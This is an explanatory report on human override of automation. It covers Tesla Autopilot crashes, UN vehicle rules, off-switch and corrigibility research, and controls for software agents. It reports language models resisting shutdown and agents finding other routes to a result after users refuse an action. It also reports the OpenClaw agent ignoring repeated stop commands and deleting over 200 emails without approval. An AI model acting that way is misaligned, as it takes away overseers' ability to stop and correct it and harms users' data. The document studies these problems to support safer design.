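An override can also switch off only part of a system. Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that manages its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. When a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed even if the driver was not steering.

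NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that in 111 of the remaining 467, the driver had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer and the car had left the road. None of these 111 crashes was fatal, compared with 13 of the 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead of it.

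The agency examined 55 of the 111 in detail, and in 43 of them the crash came less than five seconds after the driver's torque overrode Autosteer. A simple calculation shows why it can happen so fast. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If it goes straight on where the road bends, it reaches the lane line after approximately:

distance = √(2 × bend radius × space to the line)

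For a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 m, this is 40 m, which a car covers in 1.3 seconds at 110 km/h. On a straight road, a car pointing one degree off course would reach the line in about 1.5 seconds. In the Norwegian experiment on takeover controls, drivers took between 1.0 and 2.7 seconds on average to take over, even with a warning.

#### Mistaking the mode

NHTSA says that these drivers disengaged Autosteer "inadvertently or unknowingly", which covers two mistakes. One driver knocks the wheel without realising that this counts as an override. Another steers on purpose, perhaps to move away from a lorry, and lets go believing that Autosteer is still on. A higher override threshold would help the first driver but not the second, who meant to steer.

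The second driver's mistake is an example of mode confusion, in which a person believes a system is in one mode when it is in another. The IIHS survey suggests that many Tesla owners could make the same mistake, since most thought their steering assistance stayed on. The survey does not show what the drivers in the crashes believed. Eastern 401's crew had a similar problem when their autopilot stopped holding altitude but stayed on.

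Some researchers defend switching the system off after an override as a way to prevent mode confusion. A driver who thinks the assistance is off may be startled if the wheel starts to move by itself, and a system that never turns itself back on cannot cause that surprise. But this works only if drivers know that the system has switched off, and most of the Tesla owners in the survey did not expect it to.

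Ending speed control when the steering assistance switches off could help the driver notice, because many electric cars slow noticeably when nobody presses the accelerator. But slowing does not keep a car in its lane, and it could surprise the driver behind. Keeping the steering assistance on, or bringing it back within a second or so, deals with the danger more directly.

The crash counts cannot show how risky each override was, because nobody knows how many similar overrides ended safely. The true number of crashes could also be higher, because Tesla's remote data mostly covered crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also saw driver inattention as part of the cause, so it would be wrong to blame the partial shutdown alone.

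#### The recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, every one it had sold in the US with Autopilot, for a software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers engage and disengage Autosteer, according to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati, a news site. The update also suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

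NHTSA opened a new inquiry on the day it closed the old one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in the same three categories as before and describes part of the remedy as optional and easy for drivers to reverse. It does not give the number of crashes that involved a steering override, so the list does not show whether the update reduced mode confusion.

### What the United Nations rules allow

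The 2024 text of Regulation 171 and Regulation 157 both require the system to be off at the start of each journey and to turn on only when the driver deliberately switches it on. They differ more in what they allow after an override.

| Event | Driver assistance (Regulation 171) | Automated lane keeping (Regulation 157) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver accelerates more than the system | Speed control resumes by itself afterwards | System switches off if the override takes effect while the driver is holding the wheel |
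| Driver brakes harder than the system | Speed control waits for a separate action | System switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Driver steers against the system | No rule on how steering help returns | System switches off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Emergency braking stops the car | Speed control waits for the driver | System stays on and may drive off again |
| Car stops itself because the driver did not respond | Lockout at the latest after the second time | Lockout after the first time |

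Regulation 171 treats the two pedals differently because drivers press them for different reasons. Someone who speeds up from 100 to 115 km/h to pass a lorry, then lifts their foot, probably wants the car to return to 100. Someone who brakes has often seen a hazard, and the car could accelerate towards it if speed control resumed as soon as they released the pedal. All four systems in the IIHS survey followed this pattern, with the accelerator suspending the assistance and the brake cancelling all of it, including the steering.

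The difference after an emergency stop reflects who is responsible for driving. A supervising driver can decide when it is safe to move. If automated lane keeping switched off after avoiding a crash, a driver who had been reading could end up in charge of a stationary car on a motorway.

#### No automatic drop to a lesser mode

When automated lane keeping turns off, Regulation 157 forbids the car to switch automatically to any function that continues to steer or control its speed. This rules out the partial shutdown in the Tesla crashes. A driver who overrides the system by steering while holding the wheel also takes over the speed.

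Without this rule, a driver who took over from automated driving could find the car still keeping to its lane and might conclude that the system was still responsible for everything. The regulation does allow the steering support to fade out gradually, so that the driver can get used to steering again. Emergency braking and similar safety functions must stay on.

Regulation 171 has a matching rule, but it applies only when the driver switches the assistance off, not when the driver overrides it. The regulation allows one feature to be active while another is in standby, so steering assistance could pause while the car maintains its speed. The car would have to notify the driver clearly of the change and remain controllable given the driver's likely reaction time. Those requirements could prevent crashes like Tesla's, but they leave more to the judgment of the manufacturer and the approval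 authority than an outright ban would.

#### When the driver is locked out

Neither regulation locks drivers out for overriding too often. Regulation 171 requires a lockout after repeated "driver disengagement", but here that means inattention. If a driver keeps looking away, the car must warn them within five seconds, escalate the warning within another three, and begin a safe stop within another ten, for a maximum of 18 seconds. If this happens more than once, the car must keep the assistance off until the next start.

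United Nations Regulation 157 is stricter. If a driver does not respond to a transition demand, the system stops the car in a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The system then switches off, and the car may not move away without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the car. These restrictions make sense if the driver was asleep or ill, or if the manoeuvre began because of a serious fault.

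Read literally, the restart requirement also covers a driver who takes the wheel partway through the manoeuvre. A driver who responded two seconds late and is driving safely again would have to do without the system until they next parked, even though a tired driver might need the help more than most. The restart is also a weak check on whether the driver is fit to continue, because an inattentive driver can park, restart the car and switch the system on again.

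Tying the lockout to inattention at least does not discourage drivers from overriding the system. If the tenth steering correction of a journey disabled the system, a driver who had made nine would have a reason not to correct the next drift.

### Why stopping is easier than restarting

Factory machines follow the same pattern. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, anyone can stop a machine by pressing a button, which stays latched until a person resets it. Resetting the button must not start the machine, because the person at the button may not be able to see a colleague who is still reaching into the machinery. After the reset, someone must give a separate command to start it.

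The expected-cost calculation for override thresholds can be adapted to explain this. A system should come back by itself only if:

probability that the person wants it back > harm of an unwanted return ÷ (harm of an unwanted return + harm of going without it)

An unwanted restart of a factory press could crush someone's hand, while leaving the press off means losing a few minutes of production. If the unwanted restart is 1,000 times as bad as the lost production, the press should restart by itself only when there is at least a 99.9% chance that everyone wants it to. No reset button can provide that much certainty, so the standard requires a second action.

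Speed control after braking is a milder case. If an unwanted return is 20 times as harmful as going without speed control (an invented figure), the probability that the driver wants it back has to exceed 95%. Lifting a foot off the brake doesn't show that, because the driver may still be deciding what to do. Waiting also does little harm, since the driver can use the accelerator.

The same reasoning gives a different answer for steering. A stopped press is safe, and a slowing car is usually fairly safe, but a moving car without steering can leave its lane in less than two seconds. If going without steering help is as harmful as having it return when the driver doesn't want it, the system should come back whenever the driver is more likely than not to want it. That will usually be the case after a small correction within the lane, but it may not be after a sharp swerve, because the driver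 could be about to swerve back.

A single restart rule for the whole car would be a mistake. After the driver brakes, speed control can stay off until the driver turns it back on, but steering assistance should normally return by itself after a minor correction. Regulation 171 permits this combination but does not require it. A full shutdown is easier to justify for automated lane keeping, because a steering override can switch the system off only after it detects that the driver is holding the wheel. The risk is that the driver may be holding the wheel without meaning to take over.

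Making the system very easy to switch back on also has a drawback. NHTSA listed ease of engagement among the features that gave Autopilot's drivers too much confidence in it. Steering assistance that returns by itself doesn't need to be switched on, so it depends even more on good monitoring of the driver's attention.

An automatic return also has to be smooth. In the Stanford experiment, drivers who could take control by holding the wheel and return it by letting go rated the automation less safe than did drivers who had only the button. Mok and colleagues think this was because the car corrected its course sharply as soon as the driver released the wheel. The one-second wait and gradual return in the Delft simulator with the 0.2 Nm threshold would avoid this. But at 110 km/h the car travels 31 m during that second, with the driver no longer steering.

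## When may a system refuse an override?

The detailed requirements of United Nations Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, allow the system to suppress a driver's input in some situations and to delay switching off in others. The regulation's introduction, however, states that the driver can override the system "at any time".

### What Regulation 157 allows

The system may reduce or suppress an input on any control if it has detected that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. Suppose a driver looks up from a book, sees brake lights ahead and pulls the wheel left without noticing a motorcycle alongside. The car may weaken or ignore the pull. If it ignores the pull, the pull does not switch the system off. The input itself must create the risk, so this rule does not cover clumsy steering that creates no such risk.

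A collision counts as imminent if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². For a stationary obstacle, that gives a distance of:

distance = speed² ÷ (2 × 5)

At 130 km/h, this distance is 130 m, or 3.6 seconds of travel. Many cars can brake much harder than 5 m/s² on a dry road. So a driver who steers into a lane with stationary traffic 100 m ahead, intending to brake hard, might be able to stop in time, but the clause would still allow the car to suppress the steering.

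Under a separate clause, a system performing an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving to avoid a crash, may delay switching off until the imminent risk has passed. Such a delay is milder than refusing an override, because the driver's steering can take priority while the system stays on. If the car is braking hard for a stopped lorry and the driver steers towards the hard shoulder, the car can follow the steering and keep braking.

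Manufacturers may also set different override rules for severe failures, such as a loss of power or a sudden drop in tyre pressure. They must declare these rules, and the organisation that runs the approval tests must assess them.

None of these clauses requires a car to refuse anything. The suppression clause sets no minimum accuracy for detecting the collision risk, although the manufacturer must satisfy the testers that the system is safe.

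#### What the car must record

Each time the system reduces or suppresses an input, the car must record the event with the date, the time to within a second, and the software version. Investigators must be able to retrieve the record after a crash, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.

The record does not have to include how hard the driver pulled or what the system had detected. An investigator could learn that the car suppressed an input at 14:32:07, but not whether a motorcycle was really alongside. A delayed deactivation has no entry of its own, though the car must record when each emergency manoeuvre starts and ends.

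These clauses may soon apply to fewer new cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new Regulation 185 on automated driving. Participating countries can object to that regulation until the end of January 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026), and more than a fifth of them would have to do so to block it. The regulation's drafters have also been debating suppression, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated draft of provisions common the GTR and UN Regulation* (2025) lists a proposal to amend a provision on it.

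### The off-switch game

Under Regulation 157, the driver can normally override the system, which may refuse only in exceptional cases. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason of its own to accept human authority. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

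In their game, a robot is considering an action. The action has some value to a human, which may be positive or negative. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, but it does not know that value. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which has a value of zero

A rational human, in this model, allows the action if it would benefit them and switches the robot off if it would not.

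Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot is a car that could overtake a lorry. It estimates an 80% chance that its driver would welcome this, in which case overtaking is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the driver would hate it, in which case it is worth −20.

value of acting at once = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better because a rational driver stops the overtaking only when they would hate it. With other numbers too, waiting always has the higher expected value if the human is rational and the action could turn out either good or bad, even when the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

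#### How many mistakes can the human make?

Now suppose that the driver makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the overtaking is good or bad:

value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 as long as e is below one third. When acting at once is better than switching off, the general rule is:

highest tolerable error rate = expected loss ÷ (expected gain + expected loss)

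The expected gain here is 8 and the expected loss is 4. The limit falls quickly as the car becomes more confident.

| Estimated chance that the driver wants to overtake | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the driver never errs | Waiting pays if the driver errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

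Waiting can be worse than acting only if the driver stops a good overtaking, because the car then loses what it would have gained. If the driver fails to stop a bad one, the result is the same as if the car had never asked. In the 80% case, waiting is still worthwhile if a driver who catches every bad overtaking also stops up to half of the good ones.

An accidental override is a needless stop of this sort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human whose decisions are informative with a lightning strike. If the switch-off has nothing to do with the value of the action, waiting to see whether it comes is never better for the system than the better of its other two options, acting at once or switching itself off. Someone who bumps the car's off switch with a knee likewise gives the car no information about whether it should stop.

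Their own model of human error is more forgiving than a fixed error rate, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, the gain from waiting is:

gain = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of a correction

Waiting for a human's decision helps when the robot is unsure whether to act and the human is more likely to allow an action the more valuable it is, because the human may then rightly overrule the robot's best guess. Waiting does not help when the robot has good reason to be sure and the human's choices are close to random. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

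In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so a designer cannot get a better result simply by making the robot less sure of everything. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it had many options.

### Should a robot follow every order?

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the argument from switching a system off to orders in general. They wrote that a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The Aeroflot crash shows why the second case matters. A captain's son was holding the control wheel when the autopilot released the ailerons.

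In one model, a human repeatedly gives a robot orders. One robot always obeys. Another treats each order as evidence of what the human wants, then does whatever best fits its estimate. If the human sometimes gives a poor order and the robot's model of the human is correct, the second robot does better on average, but only by disobeying some orders. As it learns more, it obeys only the orders that are best for the human.

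That advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions, each described by ten features that the human might care about. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still outperformed one that always obeyed. A robot whose model left out relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a car that accounted for speed and comfort but not for a passenger's fear of tunnels might treat a request to avoid a tunnel as a mistake.

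They also proposed a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks how often its own method would have led it to follow the human's first order. If its model is correct, the method should nearly always lead it to follow that order. If it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. They advised aiming eventually for robots that decide when to follow orders, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

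### When the system's confidence is the fault

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that people need an off switch most when the system has an error, and the error may be in the part that decides whether to obey. He described a robot that has the correct goal 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so an outcome worth −50 to the human can look to the robot as if it is worth +54.

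The error does serious harm in half of those cases, or 5% of all cases. The faulty robot goes ahead even if the human tells it to shut down, because it calculates that continuing is better whatever the human wants. The harmful cases lower the average result by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

Carey then gave the robot a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now order a safe action worth 1 and shut the robot down if it does something else. The average result rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

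A hard-coded shutdown rule helps only if the command reaches it. When Carey let the faulty robot avoid the one state in which the shutdown command worked, the loss returned. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made it shut down even when nothing was wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down also failed if avoiding the button brought even a tiny benefit. He recommended a small, verified shutdown module that works even if much of the remaining software is wrong, and a design that gives the robot no reason to remove it. He thought this was feasible but did not give a complete design.

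Carey's argument also applies to the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed. If a robot's software mistakes two different actions for the same one, the robot can appear to predict the human perfectly while always doing the wrong thing. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot would pass the trial and go on ignoring shutdown commands.

The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, had a similar fault, though it did not estimate what the pilots wanted. Its designers let one sensor outweigh the pilots' pull on the column, even when that pull was a strong sign that something was wrong.

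The case for deference also depends on other conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system that already aims to benefit the human, which is an unsolved problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes another limitation, acknowledged by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which is that the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model about what the human wants. A robot that could learn the human's preferences in some other way might disable its switch, find out, and then decide. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, in a 2026 paper cited by *ShutdownMod* (2026), found that some leading language models do resist shutdown when they have unfinished tasks.

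### When the human and the system know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption and finds that a well-designed system may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Neither knows both, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, while not running it is worth zero:

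| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where a crash would be too damaging to risk. The average value is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly, and asks only about version 2.0 code. The average is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

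The assistant has a reason to bypass the human only because the human cannot tell which code the assistant has. If the assistant could tell the human, the human would refuse both mismatches and the average would rise to (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision.

The researchers found that, in some cases, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication led the assistant to defer less often. The pair's average result never became worse, but the human had less control. A car that displays some of what it has detected will not necessarily have less reason to override the driver, although in the motorcycle example a clear warning could make suppression unnecessary.

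Another approach is to have the system defer regardless of what it knows. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the system several separate goals and shows that they guarantee it will accept shutdown in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. The paper counts an off switch as working only if a human command to switch off leaves the system off.

### Suppress harmful inputs, or never refuse?

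The case for suppressing an override is strongest when the system has direct evidence that the person lacks. For example, a car may detect a motorcycle alongside when the driver, who may be startled, drunk or half asleep, steers toward it without looking. Following the driver's steering would respect their authority but endanger the motorcyclist, who has not agreed to that risk.

The case against suppression is that the car's evidence comes from the same sensors and software that may have made the override necessary. The software may assign the same confidence to a motorcycle that isn't there as to a real one. In the simulator experiment with a decoupled wheel, no driver crashed when the automation steered correctly, but all eight crashed when it swerved wrongly.

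Whether a system should refuse an override depends on how often the driver and the system are each wrong. In an invented example, drivers deliberately steer towards the next lane 10,000 times, and in 10 of those cases they have not noticed a vehicle alongside. The system detects all 10, but it also detects a vehicle that isn't there in one of every 200 other cases, or about 50 times. If it blocks the steering whenever it detects a vehicle, about five out of six blocks are mistaken.

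Most of those mistakes would only keep the car in its lane. If one in 50 blocked a swerve that the driver needed to avoid a crash, suppression would prevent ten collisions and cause one. If half did, it would still prevent ten but cause 25. The share may be closer to half in automated driving, because a driver who has been reading may touch the wheel only when something looks wrong. A test of how accurately the car detects other vehicles would not measure that share.

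### Stopping and steering are different overrides

The two positions conflict less if the rules for refusing depend on what the person is asking for. Someone who tells a system to stop wants it to do less. If the system can stop safely, a mistaken request leads to a delay or an unfinished task. Someone who steers the system is asking it to do something new, which could be far more harmful.

The formal arguments also concern different requests. The off-switch game and Carey's module are about stopping, while Milli and colleagues' robot chooses whether to follow an order for any of ten actions. A designer can accept both arguments by requiring the system to obey every stop command but letting it check other orders. In the motorcycle example, the car could suppress the pull to the left but would still have to slow down and stop if the driver asked.

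The suppression clause in Regulation 157 covers every control, including the brake, so a car could refuse to brake if it detected that braking would cause a collision with a lorry close behind. A stricter rule could allow the car to brake more gently or change lanes first, but not to refuse to stop.

The distinction does not help a driver who has to steer immediately. If the car has missed a cyclist just ahead, a stop command may come too late and the driver needs to swerve. If the car reduces the driver's input rather than suppressing it, resisting the wheel firmly but letting a harder pull succeed, a driver who has seen the cyclist still has a chance to avoid them. However, a driver who has not seen the motorcycle could also overpower the car.

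### When stopping is dangerous

In the off-switch game, switching off has a value of zero, but halting in a motorway lane can be worse than continuing. If stopping has a negative value, the driver in the overtaking example has to be right more often for waiting to be the better choice.

| Cost of stopping | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if the driver errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 − 12e | 33% of the time |
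| 5 | 7 − 15e | 20% of the time |
| 15 | 5 − 21e | 5% of the time |

A moving vehicle has to be stopped by a procedure rather than by cutting its power. If a driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be a hard shoulder or its own lane. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², so stopping from 130 km/h takes at least nine seconds and 163 m, and something has to steer throughout. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so switching off its autopilot only transfers the work to the pilots.

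*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires a system to shut down only in specified circumstances. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes 2023 work by Carey and Everitt that instead requires that shutting down cause no harm and that the human know enough to ask for it when it would help. For a car, the two approaches could work together. The driver's request to stop would always take effect, but the system would choose where to stop and keep steering until it got there. A designer who gives the car a safer place to stop can also let it obey more doubtful requests, because a needless stop on a hard shoulder does less harm than one in a live lane.

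## How should people override software agents?

A software agent runs as a loop between a language model and a program around it, which developers call a harness. The model proposes an action, such as deleting an email, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. A person can try to override the agent by sending the model a message or by making the harness block the action. The harness can block any action the model proposes, but a message works only if the model reads and acts on it.

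### Five ways to override an agent

| Means | What the person has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt before an action | Refuse, or leave the prompt unanswered | The person approves out of habit |
| Interrupt during the work | Press a key or a stop button | The current action finishes anyway |
| Takeover of the browser or screen | Take control and do the step by hand | The person notices the problem too late |
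| Halt from another device | Send an instruction that reaches the agent's computer | The instruction arrives late or has no effect |
| Undo afterwards | Restore an earlier version | No earlier version exists |

An agent that uses approval prompts waits to act until the person says yes, so refusing takes no effort. In a car, by contrast, the automation continues unless the driver acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched with a default of asking before every file change and shell command, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws on building one harness and testing ten others by hand, records how five of them handled unanswered prompts. Four waited without a time limit. This prevents the agent from acting without approval, but an overnight job can stall at a harmless question.

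One approval can also cover later actions. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex let users choose between approving a single action and giving permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. A user who has given the wider permission has to interrupt the agent to stop an action covered by that permission.

In Claude Code, pressing Escape interrupts the agent. This low threshold suits the work because a user who presses the key by accident can usually tell the agent to carry on. An interruption can also change the task without ending it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, covers additions, revisions and retractions. A user might ask for a hotel as well as a flight, change the date, or drop the flight. Some harnesses hold these messages until the agent has finished, while others pass them to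 the model at the next step. Even in the second case, a ten-minute command can delay a message by up to ten minutes.

In a takeover, the person takes control of the browser or the mouse. OpenAI's browser agent Operator, released in January 2025, handed control to the user for steps such as typing a password. If a product treated any mouse movement as a takeover, bumping the desk could interrupt the agent, just as a driver's knee can switch off a car's automated steering. A takeover button prevents this but takes longer to find. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) counts each unbroken run of steps under human control as one intervention, and also measures how often people hand control back.

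A person can take over only if they notice that something is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites two 2026 experiments on this. Tang and colleagues found that supervising a screen-using agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages, but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. Li and colleagues found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them.

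A halt sent from another device has to pass through a messaging service or the maker's servers before it reaches the harness. Joshi describes one design that lets a locked phone refuse an action but not approve it. This makes sense because a short notification may not show what the person would be approving, while a mistaken refusal does little harm.

An undo feature can restore only what the agent's software has saved. When Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code in September 2025, users could press Escape twice to return files to an earlier state. The checkpoints covered the agent's own edits but not changes made by shell commands.

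### What users do with these controls

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the main figures.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
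| Work steps that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

The new users had fewer than 50 sessions behind them. The automatic approval rate passed 40% at about 750 sessions.

Experienced users both approve more and interrupt more. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action at the prompt, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but they do not show whether the interruptions came in time. Some of the change may also reflect settings. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so people who wanted the agent to be more independent from the start may have needed time to configure it.

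The agent can also pause to ask the person a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Such questions help when the model detects its own uncertainty, but not when it is confidently doing the wrong thing.

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) relayed an approval rate of 93% in March. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command and takes little effort to change. People may also reject a plan because they want a different result,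 not because it is dangerous.

Many users remove the approval prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Bypassing the checks can cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

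### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic also measured how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands.

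The published counts also show how much the two checks overlap.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the classifier and a human had both reviewed every command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. A human who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, because the testers' attention seems to have faded with repetition.

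The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also covers only how often dangerous commands were caught, and an override also needs to avoid blocking safe ones. A classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, but nobody could use it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that about 0.4% of safe actions were wrongly blocked in real use, or one in every 250. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so the rate may be different now. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure includes both mistaken and correct blocks.

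Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

When people catch few dangerous commands, they spend a lot of time answering prompts for each one they stop. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and that each prompt takes three seconds to answer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, people answer about 7,400 prompts for each dangerous command they stop, which takes about six hours. At 5%, they answer 20,000, which takes nearly 17 hours. That time could still be well spent if the command would have destroyed a company's database, but not if it would have deleted a temporary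 file.

### Asking less often

Clinicians who see too many drug alerts learn to click past them, and users of agents seem to do the same with approval requests. Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from August 2026. When a classifier blocks an action in this mode, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

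Automatic review leaves the user with fewer decisions, but also less say over how the system makes them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer over which users had little or no control. People can also set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose one standing rule for each kind of consequence before a simulated day began. Such rules spare people many repeated decisions, but a permission that was sensible when the user set it may not fit what the agent is doing later.

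The wording of a prompt also matters, because the model often writes the description that the user reads and can describe a dangerous command in calm terms. Joshi recommends that the harness put its own warning before the model's description. A prompt could also state the effect of a command, such as "deletes 500 emails permanently", instead of only showing the code.

Even a clear approval prompt may leave out information a person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that a person may not be able to judge an action from the action alone. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder and later ask to make that folder public. Each step could seem reasonable, so the person would have to remember the first when approving the second to realize that the list would become public.

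Refusing an action does not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that after a refusal, agents look for another way to finish the task. This is useful if the user objected to the method, but it gets around the refusal if they objected to the result. A harness can reduce the risk by telling the model who refused, that the action did not happen, and whether it may try another way. The model could still ignore this, so the harness also has to detect the same action in a different form.

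### A typed stop and an enforced stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. On the main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

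Yue told the agent to stop several times from her phone, but it didn't. She then ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. The agent later produced a message admitting that it had broken her instruction.

According to Yue, the agent lost the instruction during compaction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also records this explanation. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and the summary apparently left out the rule about waiting for approval.

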